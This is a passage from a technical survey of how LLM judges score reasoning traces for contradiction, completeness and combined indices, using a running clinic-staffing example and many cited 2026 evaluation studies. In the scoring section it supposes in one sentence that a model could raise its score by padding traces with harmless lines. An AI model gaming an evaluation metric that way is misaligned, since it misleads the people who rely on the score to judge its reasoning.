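Even a perfect detector of pairs would miss some contradictions. Take three statements:

- Ana or Ben is on duty.
- Ana is not on duty.
- Ben is not on duty.

The first two steps can both be true if Ben is on duty, the first and third if Ana is, and the second and third if neither is. All three cannot be true together.

Version D partly works this way. "The clinic can see all the booked patients" conflicts with the combination of 50 bookings and a capacity of 42, but not with either alone, since the capacity might be 60 or there might be only 30 bookings. A pairwise check catches version D only because the last line is a request for cover for 8. If the model had stopped after the inserted line, every pair would have passed.

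Checking triples as well would still miss some contradictions. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that sets of any size can be consistent in every pair but inconsistent as a whole, and describes conflicts that need every statement in the set. In a version of the second case, N people sit in a circle, each working either mornings or evenings, and each of N statements specifies whether one person works the same shift as the next. Going once round the circle must end on the starting shift, so the number of "different" statements must be even. If it is odd, the N statements cannot all be true, but removing any one of them allows the rest to be true together. Few traces are likely to contain anything so complicated, but a short version, such as three dates that are consistent in pairs but not together, is easy to imagine.

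He and colleagues base their method, QXR, on the minimal conflicting set, a group of statements that is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The Ana and Ben set has three members, and the *Moonstruck* conflict has two. QXR asks an LLM judge whether a whole set is consistent and, if not, splits it in half. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If both halves are consistent, the conflict involves statements from each, and the method shrinks one half while still including the other in each check. With a perfect judge, the number of calls needed to find a conflict of size k among N statements grows in proportion to k log N. For a conflicting pair among 40 statements, that is far fewer than the 780 calls needed to check every pair. The method returns a short list of lines that a reader can check.

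### From contradictions to a score

After a judge finds the contradictions in a trace, a researcher has to turn them into a score. One rule fails any trace that contains a contradiction. Another reports the share of statements involved in contradictions. A third starts at 1 and subtracts a penalty for each contradiction, down to a minimum of 0. The table compares these rules at two trace lengths. The middle columns assume one real contradiction between two statements and a perfect detector. The last two columns assume a trace with no contradictions and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of statement pairs, with independent errors.

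| Rule | 6 statements, one conflict | 40 statements, one conflict | 6 statements, false alarms only | 40 statements, false alarms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any contradiction fails the trace | fails | fails | 14% of traces fail | nearly all fail |
| Share of statements in a conflict | 33% | 5% | 5% on average | 32% on average |
| Subtract 0.2 per conflict | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.97 on average | 0 for about nine in ten |

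With the share, a real contradiction counts for less as the trace grows, so a model could improve its score by adding harmless lines, even if its answer depended on the disputed statement. The fixed penalty avoids this, and a researcher can refine it by subtracting more for a conflict that affects the answer than for one in an aside. But with a pairwise detector, false alarms add up under the penalty as fast as they do under the pass-or-fail rule. ROSCOE's score has a milder form of this problem because it depends on the pair rated most contradictory, and extra pairs can raise that maximum rating but never lower it.

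The penalty also depends on what counts as one conflict. If a single wrong statement contradicts ten others, a program that counts contradictory pairs will subtract for ten conflicts. It could instead count the fewest statements that must be deleted to make the rest consistent. In one collection that He and colleagues built, the sets of statements contained up to 28 minimal conflicts, but none needed more than 8 deletions. The number of deletions seems closer to the number of mistakes the writer made.

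In *MiraMind*, the mental-health benchmark, the contradiction rate is the share of steps that the judge, GPT-5-mini (August 2025 version), labels as contradicting. In the main results, a trace with a wrong final answer gets zero on every measure. Zero is the worst grade for coherence but the best possible contradiction rate, so a model that got every question wrong would appear free of contradictions. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, has a rate of 4.1% in the main results and 8.3% on its correct answers alone. The order of the models is the same in both versions, so the main figures can still be used to compare models, but not to estimate how often a model contradicts itself.

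### Ideas the model tries and then drops

A small change makes version D acceptable: "The clinic can see all the booked patients. No, 42 is fewer than 50, so it can't." The trace still contains two statements that cannot both be true, but the second retracts the first. A proof by contradiction states something false on purpose: "Suppose the clinic can see everyone. Then 42 places are enough for 50 patients, which is impossible, so it can't." A judge that looks for conflicts between sentences will mark down both traces, although both are good reasoning.

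The judge therefore has to know whether each statement, by the end of the trace, is asserted, supposed for the sake of argument, attributed to somebody else, or withdrawn. Only the asserted statements need to be true together. *SHIELDA* (2025), which deals with failures in AI agents, describes contradictory reasoning as asserting a claim and its negation with no new information in between. That works for conversations, where new facts arrive from outside. In a trace, a model often reverses a claim because of its own calculation. It is hard to decide whether a result such as "42 is fewer than 50" is new information or was implicit from the start, and easier to recognise an explicit withdrawal.

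A judge that excuses withdrawn lines still needs to check any lines that depend on them. Suppose a model computes 3 × 14 as 46, subtracts to get 4, corrects the product to 42, and still answers 4. It has withdrawn the 46 but kept the 4, which conflicts with the corrected product. This is one of the more useful things a contradiction check could find, but a judge that skips everything near a "wait" will miss it.

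People find such traces difficult as well. Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the reasoning branched or corrected itself, and one asked for a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors.

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tests abductive reasoning, the search for a plausible explanation of some evidence. It uses gpt-oss-120b as a judge to score backtracking separately from "unresolved contradiction". Across eight models, unresolved contradictions were more common in traces that ended in a wrong answer. The difference appeared in the very first steps, before the models had settled on an explanation, so these contradictions may be an early sign of a wrong answer. The researchers read samples of the judge's output and revised its prompts, but they did not systematically test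 its accuracy, so the judge may sometimes have confused backtracking with unresolved contradiction.

*MiraMind* trains an 8-billion-parameter model, Mindora, on reasoning rewritten to remove backtracking, and trains a second version without the rewriting. Among correct answers, the contradiction rate was 2.9% with the rewriting and 7.8% without it, which the paper interprets as a loss of reliability. But in the paper's example from the second version, the model is discussing a client who blames herself for her sister's mistake. It suggests one label for the client's error, then reconsiders and settles on another, which is correct. If the judge labels such revisions as contradictions, much of the increase reflects a change of style. The human check of the judge doesn't show whether this happens, because it covered the graded scales and not the contradiction labels.

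### A judge that counted reports as errors

The best-documented case of this mistake comes from teams of agents rather than single traces, and the contradictions are with known facts rather than between steps. The judge treated a statement the writer only mentioned as one the writer believed. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-scores the outputs of an earlier version of the project and withdraws that version's main conclusion.

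In the experiment, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor planned a trip. Six facts were fixed, including the destination and the arrival airport, but the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city and airport. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in the other each agent received the full output of the other two. The original judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the six facts and one output, and flagged each fact that was incompatible with any statement in the output. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agents, the average share of flagged facts rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with them. Rodrigues concluded that the booking agent's error had spread to the others.

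However, many of the flagged outputs were warnings. For example, a planner's output that reads "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" mentions the wrong city to correct it. In October 2026 Rodrigues had three newer judges (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) label each fact in 1,832 saved outputs as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly or absent. Rodrigues fixed the analysis plan before the first call. Each label was decided by a majority of the judges, who agreed well on what an output asserted (0.763 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters).

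| What counts as an error | No messages | All outputs shared | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incompatible statement, original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 (0.225 to 0.305) |
| Any wrong value mentioned, new judges | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 (0.152 to 0.247) |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 (0.153 to 0.288) |
| Wrong value asserted as the writer's own | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 (−0.046 to +0.004) |

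The second row is the sum of the two below it, so the whole increase is in the reports. By majority label, none of the 50 planner and advisor outputs written after the agents had seen each other's work asserted the wrong destination; 49 attributed it to another source, and one gave the correct city. The original prompt gave GPT-4o-mini the wrong question. It is unlikely that the model was simply a weak judge, because the new judges also reproduced most of the original increase when Rodrigues counted mentions.

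The corrected result is less certain than the failure of the old one. It is based on 10 trials with shared outputs, and no person has checked the labels. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agents, 2 of 40 shared outputs asserted the wrong destination. In November, Rodrigues ran 40 new trials per condition with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. Sharing outputs lowered the rate of asserted errors by 0.051 if both judges had to agree on an error, and raised it by 0.016 if either was enough. A little of the error may therefore still spread.

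The divergence was wider with a stronger model. With Claude Opus 5.5 as both the agents and the judge, in 16 trials per condition, sharing outputs cut the rate of asserted errors from 0.156 to 0.018 but raised the rate of mentioned errors from 0.345 to 0.573. Both rates moved in the same directions with Claude Fable 5.1 as a second judge. Anyone using the old score to choose how agents communicate would have rejected output sharing, even though it reduced false claims. Applied to a single trace, the same prompt would give a better score to a model that silently drops a bad idea than to one that names it and explains what is wrong with it.

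### How well models find contradictions

Reasoning models are much better at detecting contradictions, at least in small puzzles. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a test in which models received contradictory relations between places on a fictional map and had to either infer how two places were related or point out the inconsistency. Over 380 samples, GPT-4o pointed out the inconsistency 15% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, DeepSeek-R1 58% and o4-mini 99%. The GPT-4o result matters for older coherence scores, many of which came from that model or a smaller version of it, because a judge that misses the contradictions in such a map is unlikely to notice one like the Ana and Ben conflict in a trace.

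Contradictions are harder to find in long prose. Some documents in ContraDoc, a 2024 collection, include a sentence that contradicts another part of the text. The contradictions fall into eight types, including negation ("Zully donated her kidney" against "Zully never donated her kidney"), mismatched numbers, opposed opinions or moods, and mutually exclusive relations. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o classified 74% of the documents correctly, and Llama 3.2 about 63%, when the researchers combined several answers from each model. On a paired version of the collection, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76%, but only 58% of the documents it flagged contained a contradiction. These figures combine all eight types, so they don't show whether some types are easier to find than others.

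The tests by He and colleagues use newer judges and sets of about 30 short claims, which is closer to the length of a trace. They prompted each judge to return the largest consistent subset, then compared the result with QXR's. On sets made from VitaminC, where claims differ by small factual edits, Claude Opus 4.6 alone kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept, and about a third of those it kept should have been removed. With QXR, the same model kept 97%, and fewer than 2% of those it kept should have been removed. On sets made from FEVER, where the conflicts are often simpler, Opus 4.6 kept 98% unaided and did slightly better than with QXR. The kind of contradiction therefore matters a great deal, even for a strong model from 2026. However, every conflict in the VitaminC sets is between two claims, so those results don't show how well either approach finds a contradiction that needs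 three.

On the VitaminC sets, most of the judges removed good claims along with contradictory ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left almost no contradictions but discarded 38% of the good claims. He et al. conclude that noticing a conflict and locating it are separate abilities. This favours the pass-or-fail rule when the judge reads the whole trace at once, because the judge only has to notice that something is wrong. Measuring the share of conflicting steps requires the judge to find the right steps, and a judge that wrongly flags others will inflate the share.

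The effect of distance is still largely unmeasured. In version D the clashing lines are close together, but a long trace can state a figure near the start and contradict it hundreds of lines later. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026), a benchmark for open-weight models, leaves the distance in meaning between a contradiction and the chain's conclusion to future work. It also leaves open whether models that fail to report a contradiction identify it in their reasoning but omit it from the answer.

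## Completeness: whether anything the conclusion needs is missing

A judge can find a contradiction by comparing lines within the trace, but it can only detect a missing line by comparing the trace with a separate standard for what the trace should contain. Two judges with different standards can therefore disagree about whether a trace is complete and both be right.

### Complete by what standard?

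Researchers use at least four standards.

- *The task's requirements.* In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), GPT-5.4 judges whether mathematical proofs are complete, and its prompt includes the instructions that the proof-writing model received. They forbid skipping computation steps but allow well-known theorems, which the prompt takes to include any theorem with a Wikipedia article.
- *A reference solution.* The judge checks the trace against points from a worked solution or an expert's list. For the top completeness grade, Jiang and colleagues accept "clinically defensible equivalents" of the required components, so a response that reaches a diagnosis by another sound route loses nothing.
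- *Entailment.* The trace must state enough premises for its conclusion to follow.
- *A reader's needs.* The trace must spell out whatever its intended reader couldn't supply. A prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tells the judge to flag a gap in a proof only if the proof depends on the step and a competent reader couldn't justify it by standard methods.

Even entailment doesn't give a single list of required items. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimal support for a conclusion as a set of premises that entails it and has no smaller subset that does. One conclusion can have several minimal supports. In the paper's example, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort. A checklist based on the PIN would fail a complete argument based on the escort. The problems in the benchmark have between 2 and 19 such routes,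 so a fair score has to compare each trace with the route it takes.

Graders differ in how much they let a solution leave out. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that human graders often accommodate skipped steps and interpret what a student meant. It recommends writing down a course's expectations about skipped steps before a model grades anything. Detailed marking schemes don't remove all disagreement. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts grade 48 deliberately flawed solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. Those grades cover correctness as well as completeness.

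With a standard in place, the usual score is a ratio:

completeness = (required items that the trace covers) / (items that the standard requires)

Version B of the clinic trace, which leaves out the multiplication, gets a different result under each of two standards.

| Standard | Required items | Covered by version B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution (version A) | staff and their capacity; 3 × 14 = 42; 50 bookings; 50 − 42 = 8; cover for 8 | all except the multiplication | 4/5 = 0.8 |
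| Premises from which the answer follows | three nurses; 14 patients each; 50 bookings | all | 3/3 = 1 |

The ratio weights every item equally, so a trace that lost its last line, and with it the answer, would also get 0.8 under the first standard. The result also depends on how the judge treats partial coverage. The judge prompt in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), a benchmark for factual completeness, has four verdicts for each item: met, partly met, missing and contradicted. Version B mentions 42, so a judge might call the multiplication partly met. If that earned half credit, the score would rise to 0.9.

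### Premises that nobody writes down

The scores in the second row of the table are lenient. Neither version A nor version B states that patients beyond the nurses' capacity need cover from elsewhere, and the last line doesn't strictly follow without that premise. If the list of required premises includes it, both versions score 3/4, even though version A had seemed complete.

Ordinary arguments often leave out premises. "The road is icy, so drive slowly" omits the danger of driving fast on ice, and a speaker who added it would sound odd. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. The missing part is often what Toulmin called the warrant. Listeners supply it without noticing. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis described how they accommodate a speaker by accepting whatever a remark takes for granted.

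Accommodation, in which the reader supplies unstated premises, needs a limit. Otherwise, adding the premise "if everything said so far is true, then the conclusion is true" would make any argument complete, even "three nurses are on duty, so the moon is full." A usable standard therefore allows only unstated premises that the intended reader already accepts and would think of. Judging sufficiency, one of the criteria for argument quality, also requires deciding what a reader may fill in.

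This is why people can describe version B in different ways. Someone comparing it with version A would call it incomplete, while in Lee and Hockenmaier's terms its subtraction is valid but badly connected. Both descriptions refer to the same missing line, and a judge whose only criterion is whether the reasoning is "complete" has to choose between them.

### Deleting steps from correct solutions

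In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested judges on traces they had deliberately damaged. They measured whether steps follow from earlier steps ("causality") and whether any are missing ("coverage"), though they call this "faithfulness", which is a different property.

They started from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people labelled every step. They kept 450 solutions with at least five steps, all labelled correct and useful. The median solution had 13 steps. They placed all the damage between 30% and 90% of the way through, so that a judge couldn't succeed by reading only the beginning and the end.

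For the first half of the benchmark, a model rewrote one step of each solution so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps, for instance by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The judges then did two tasks. In one, they saw the earlier steps and the altered step and decided whether it followed. In the other, they read the whole solution and identified the first bad step, or reported that there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to count false alarms.

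| Judge | One step: detected | One step: false alarms | Whole trace: detected | Whole trace: exact step named | Whole trace: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

All three judges date from 2025 and are well behind the models of late 2026. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps when given steps one at a time, partly because it also rejected many sound ones. In the whole-trace task, the judges were better at detecting that a trace contained an error than at locating it, and when they got the location wrong, they tended to choose a step before the error. The altered steps that o4-mini wrongly accepted had fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught, so detection may be worse for reasoning written in prose.

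The false alarms on whole traces matter more than the detection rates suggest. If one trace in ten contained a bad step, only about a fifth of the traces flagged at o4-mini's rates would be bad. The printed prompts may explain some of the false alarms. They contain the steps but not the question, so a judge could reasonably flag a step that takes a number from the question. In the clinic trace, "Fifty patients have bookings" would seem to have no source.

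The second half of the benchmark concerns completeness. Mittal and Arike randomly deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle region, which gave 1,800 shortened traces. They always kept the first three steps and the last two, so the share of the whole trace removed is smaller than these percentages. In a 13-step solution, the middle region has eight steps, and 70% deletion removes six of them.

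The judges graded each trace from 0 to 4, this time with the question in view. A 4 means all the reasoning is present, a 3 means most of it is, and a 2 means several important steps are missing. The rubric's examples are demanding. A trace that does all the arithmetic for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides 3 and 4 but never names the Pythagorean theorem gets a 3, although few readers would need the name.

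| Middle steps deleted | Reference grade | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The average grades fall as more steps are deleted, but even at 70% deletion they stay near 3, the grade for "most, but not all" of the steps. The grades are also poor at separating one trace from another. At 70% deletion, their Spearman correlation with the reference grades was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1. At 10% deletion, it was 0.15 or less for every judge. Such grades could reveal that a whole batch of traces is missing many more steps than before, but they are a poor basis for deciding which traces to send back. Mittal and Arike recommend them for triage only.

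GPT-4.1, one of the three judges, also produced the reference grades, using the same rubric but with the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. No person graded the shortened traces. There is little sign that this dual role favoured GPT-4.1 as a judge, since o4-mini's average was closer to the reference at every level of deletion.

The arrangement does allow a useful comparison between GPT-4.1's grades with and without the list. At 70% deletion, they averaged 2.95 without it and 2.17 with it. GPT-4.1 may have missed real gaps until they were listed, or the list may have made it count every deletion as a loss, including steps that any reader could restore. We can't tell from the grades which explanation is right, because the random deletions removed trivial steps along with important ones.

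### Judges that supply the missing step

Wu and colleagues describe a formal logic problem in which one rule is that if A and B are both true, then C is true. A solution by QwQ-32B derived C from A and B without citing the rule. Prover9, an automated theorem prover, rejected the step because A and B alone do not entail C. The LLM judges accepted it, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a tendency to supply missing premises.

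This is one worked case, with no estimate of how often it happens. The rule missing from the step was among the problem's premises, so C does follow from the problem as a whole, just as 42 follows from the clinic question. The step fails only by the stricter standard that each step must cite everything it uses. Filling gaps is more dangerous when the judge supplies a rule found in neither the problem nor the reasoning.

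The same problem also produced the opposite error. Another solution concluded in one step that there was no infection, using three premises: either P or Q is true, P rules out infection, and Q rules out infection. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as judge, rejected this valid inference. When the same model only translated the step into formal logic and Prover9 checked it, the step passed. Over a larger sample, the translator and prover together matched human verdicts on 98.8% of steps. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as a direct judge matched 77.3%, or 87.2% with extended thinking, even though it had a reference solution. These figures cover errors in both directions.

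*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, October 2026) measured how often judges accept solutions with a missing step. Four small open-weight models read worked solutions and decided whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some were missing a required computational step, and some contained an invented supporting fact.

| Judge | Flagged: intact | Flagged: step deleted | Flagged: fact invented | Passed despite deleted step |
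|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% | 95.3% |

The figure for Qwen2.5-3B means little because that model approved nearly everything. The Gemma-4-26B result is more informative because that model flagged invented facts about six times as often as deleted steps, so a general tendency to approve doesn't explain its leniency toward deletions. A judge can compare an invented fact with the problem, but it has to reconstruct the argument to find a deleted step.

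Madiraju offers a good defence of the judges. They were asked whether the answer followed, and an answer can follow from a solution that skips a step the reader can infer. A judge that passed version B under this instruction would be applying it correctly. The prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* would require the same verdict, since any competent reader can multiply 3 by 14. The high pass rates show that these judges seldom fail a solution because a step was deleted, but they don't show that the judges accept bad reasoning.

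### Tolerance or blindness

A judge that passes a trace with a missing step may have detected the gap and accepted it, or may have failed to detect it. Madiraju names two controls that would help distinguish these cases: solutions known to be invalid, and an explicit instruction to check that every step is present. A full experiment would also vary whether a reader could recover the deleted material. In the clinic problem, a reader can fill the gap if the multiplication is deleted, but not if the figure of 14 is removed from both the question and the trace, because nothing would then support the 42.

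| Damage | Instruction to the judge | Tolerant judge | Judge blind to omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable step deleted | Does the answer follow? | passes | passes |
| Recoverable step deleted | Is every step written out? | flags | passes |
| Unrecoverable material deleted | Does the answer follow? | flags | passes |
| Wrong calculation | Does the answer follow? | flags | flags |

The wrong calculation is meant to identify a judge that approves everything. If the deleted steps in Madiraju's test were recoverable, the test covers only the first row, where a judge that tolerates missing steps gives the same result as one that doesn't notice them.

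Several other studies come closer to the second row because their judges had explicit instructions about completeness. One is the coverage test in C2-Faith, with the uncertainty about its reference grades described above. Another, with newer judges, is in *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which concerns decisions under written rules, such as whether to accept a claim. In its opening example, two traces correctly reject the same claim. One rejects it for missing a deadline but overlooks a valid waiver. The other acknowledges the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it.

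Zhao and colleagues count a response as complete only if it states every required judgement with its rule and evidence, and combines them correctly. They admit this is stricter than requiring a sufficient proof, because a response may have to address every condition even when one of them settles the case. Across six models, 24.8% to 76.7% of correct answers were incomplete by this standard. Instructing the models to cover everything in free prose lowered the average share of incomplete answers by only about 2 percentage points.

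Fifteen LLM judges then estimated whether each response was complete, using a rubric that spelled out the strict standard. Their scores are AUROCs, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete response above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so 50% is chance. Among correct answers, the best judge scored 57.3%, and GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) scored 56.0%. When wrong answers were included, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose to 70.5%, which suggests that much of what the judges detected was incorrectness.

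Tolerance is a poor explanation for this result, since the rubric told the judges not to excuse omissions. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the completeness labels reached 69.2% on the same correct answers, so the responses did contain usable clues. But the judges had to do more than notice omissions. A response also fails on completeness if it states a required judgement wrongly, and the judges had to work out the requirements from the rules without a checklist. Three experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the automatic labels on 87% of responses.

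In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) gave a definition of incomplete reasoning to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model wrote a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning, then judged whether the reasoning was incomplete. The pooled result was −0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This result may reflect how the test responses were written rather than a failing in the judges. In the prompt's sample response, the question asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete reason is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. That reason is sufficient because it rules out the other three options. It also proves that 11 is prime, since any composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3. A model that judged this reasoning complete would be right, but the test would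 count it as inconsistent.

The evidence on unrecoverable gaps is a single suggestive case. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a university-level proof about the dual of a plane graph that failed to assume the graph was connected. Without that assumption the claim fails for some graphs, so a reader can't excuse the omission as routine working. A human expert gave the proof 0.5 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0.9 and praised its structure without mentioning the missing assumption.

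None of these studies crosses both instructions with both kinds of gap.

### Searching backward from the answer

Another approach is to start at the answer and look for a path back to the question. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with LogicScore, a method for questions that require a chain of facts. LogicScore addresses the local-global gap, in which each statement in a response can be true while the chain between question and answer is broken.

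The method works as follows:

1. A language model splits the response into single statements.
2. The program takes the correct answer from the benchmark and finds the statements that mention it.
3. The model converts each of these into two entities and a relation. The search moves to the other entity and looks for another statement that mentions it.
4. If the search reaches an entity from the question, completeness is 1. If it runs out of statements, completeness is 0.

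One of their questions is who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. The response names the guitarist, Steve Stevens, and one of his albums. It then says that Warner Bros. Records is in Burbank and belongs to Warner Music Group, the correct answer. The search starts from Warner Music Group and stops at Warner Bros. Records because no statement connects the label to Stevens, so completeness is 0. A judge might have missed this gap by relying on outside knowledge of Stevens's label.

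On MuSiQue, the search found a full path in 59% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses and 61% of o3's. But another model, given only the question and the long response, recovered the original short answer in 94% and 96% of cases. A reader can therefore often find the answer in a response that never connects it to the question. Some of the missing paths may instead be extraction errors, because GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, built the paths. On 100 sampled responses, overlap with human judgements of completeness was 91% for MuSiQue and 98% for a second dataset, compared with 84% and 82% for a direct LLM judge.

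LogicScore would not catch the gap in version B of the clinic trace. Starting from 8, the search finds "50 − 42 = 8" and stops with a score of 1, because that step contains 50, a number from the question. The search needs only one path, so it doesn't check the branch with the unexplained 42. Yan and colleagues tested only questions with chain-shaped solutions, where this problem is less likely to arise. For arithmetic, the program would have to trace every number in a step back to the question, and it would then find no source for 42.

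Starting the search from the correct answer also mixes completeness with correctness. Version E assumes four nurses and concludes that the clinic needs no cover. The correct answer, 8, never appears, so the search can't begin and the trace gets 0, although no step is missing from its argument.

A path also doesn't guarantee that the answer follows, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. The search matches shared names but doesn't check whether the relations between them support the conclusion. For example, a sentence saying that Stevens turned down a contract with Warner Bros. Records would have completed the path.

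## Combining the three sub-scores into one index

Suppose a judge grades a trace for logical flow (F), freedom from contradiction (N) and completeness (C), each from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. Version D of the clinic trace, which contradicts itself in one line, might get F = 0.95, N = 0.20 and C = 0.95. A trace that is mediocre throughout might get 0.68 on all three. The rule that combines the sub-scores determines which trace gets the higher index.

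| Rule | Formula | Contradictory trace (0.95, 0.20, 0.95) | Mediocre trace (0.68, 0.68, 0.68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (F + N + C) / 3 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Weighted sum, with half the weight on N | 0.25F + 0.5N + 0.25C | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Geometric mean | (F · N · C)^(1/3) | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Minimum | min(F, N, C) | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Pass-fail gate, then mean | 0 if N < 0.5; otherwise (F + N + C) / 3 | 0 | 0.68 |

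### How far strength makes up for weakness

The arithmetic mean allows full compensation, so a gain of 0.1 in flow cancels a loss of 0.1 in either of the other sub-scores, however low that sub-score already is. The contradictory trace would still have the higher index until its N fell to 0.14.

A weighted sum also allows full compensation, but at a different exchange rate. Its general form is

I = (w_F F + w_N N + w_C C) / (w_F + w_N + w_C),

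which *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, applies to any number of criteria. With the weights in the table, a loss of 0.1 in N takes a gain of 0.2 in flow to offset. If w_N is the share of the weight on freedom from contradiction, the contradictory trace scores 0.95 − 0.75w_N, so it leads only while that share is below 0.36. Equal weights put the share at 0.33, which makes its win on the arithmetic mean a fragile one.

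Under the geometric mean, high sub-scores only partly compensate for a low one, and the lower it is, the more the others must rise to offset a further drop. For the contradictory trace, a 0.01 change in N affects the index as much as a change of almost 0.05 in flow. Even perfect flow and completeness would raise its index only to 0.58, well below that of the mediocre trace.

The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts, which matters because judges often grade from 1 to 5. Suppose one trace has grades of 5, 2 and 5, and another has 4, 3 and 4. Dividing every grade by 5 gives geometric means of 0.74 and 0.73. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so that the worst grade becomes 0, gives 0.63 and 0.66, which reverses the order. The arithmetic mean ranks the first trace higher in both cases.

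If the index is the minimum of the three sub-scores, a high sub-score cannot offset a low one. When a trace's lowest sub-score is 0.20 for contradiction, improving its flow does not raise the index, and one mistaken low grade from the judge determines the result.

With a gate, high sub-scores cannot make up for one below the threshold, but they can fully make up for a low one above it if the sub-scores are then averaged. With flow and completeness at 0.95, a trace with an N of 0.49 would score 0 and one with 0.51 would score 0.80. A gate therefore suits defects that a program or judge can detect reliably. *Dr.Credit* (2026), another training method for research agents, adds up five rewards with fixed weights, 70% of it from rubric grades, but sets the sum to 0 if it cannot extract a final report from the agent's output.

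None of these rules is right for every purpose. Version D flows well, but one line says that all the patients have places and another asks for cover for 8. Good flow doesn't help a manager who has to act on that version, so the gate or the geometric mean fits that use. An editor choosing which of the two traces to repair might reasonably prefer the contradictory one, because deleting a single line would fix it.

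### Stated weights and effective weights

The weights in a formula don't show how much each sub-score affects the results. Give each of the three a weight of one third, and suppose that over a batch of traces they vary independently, with standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of 0.02 for flow, 0.05 for freedom from contradiction and 0.20 for completeness. The variance of the index, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then

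Var(I) = w_F² σ_F² + w_N² σ_N² + w_C² σ_C².

Because the weights are equal, flow, freedom from contradiction and completeness contribute to the index's variance in the ratio 0.0004 to 0.0025 to 0.04. Completeness accounts for about 93% of the variance (0.04/0.0429), freedom from contradiction for about 6% and flow for about 1%, so ranking the batch by this index would in practice mean ranking it by completeness.

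The terms don't separate so neatly when sub-scores rise and fall together. *Weights and Importance in Composite Indicators*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, measures importance with Pearson's correlation ratio,

S_i = Var(E[I | x_i]) / Var(I),

the share of the index's variance that knowing sub-score x_i alone would account for. Statisticians have applied the same measure to the Human Development Index, two university league tables and other indices, and they seldom found a match between the stated weights and the actual influence of the components.

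The mismatch arises partly because people use "weight" in two senses. *Step 5*, a set of training slides by Kovacic from the same centre, separates a component's importance from its trade-off against the others. In a weighted sum, the stated weights fix only the trade-off. Importance also depends on how much each component varies, so it can change from batch to batch even when the formula stays the same.

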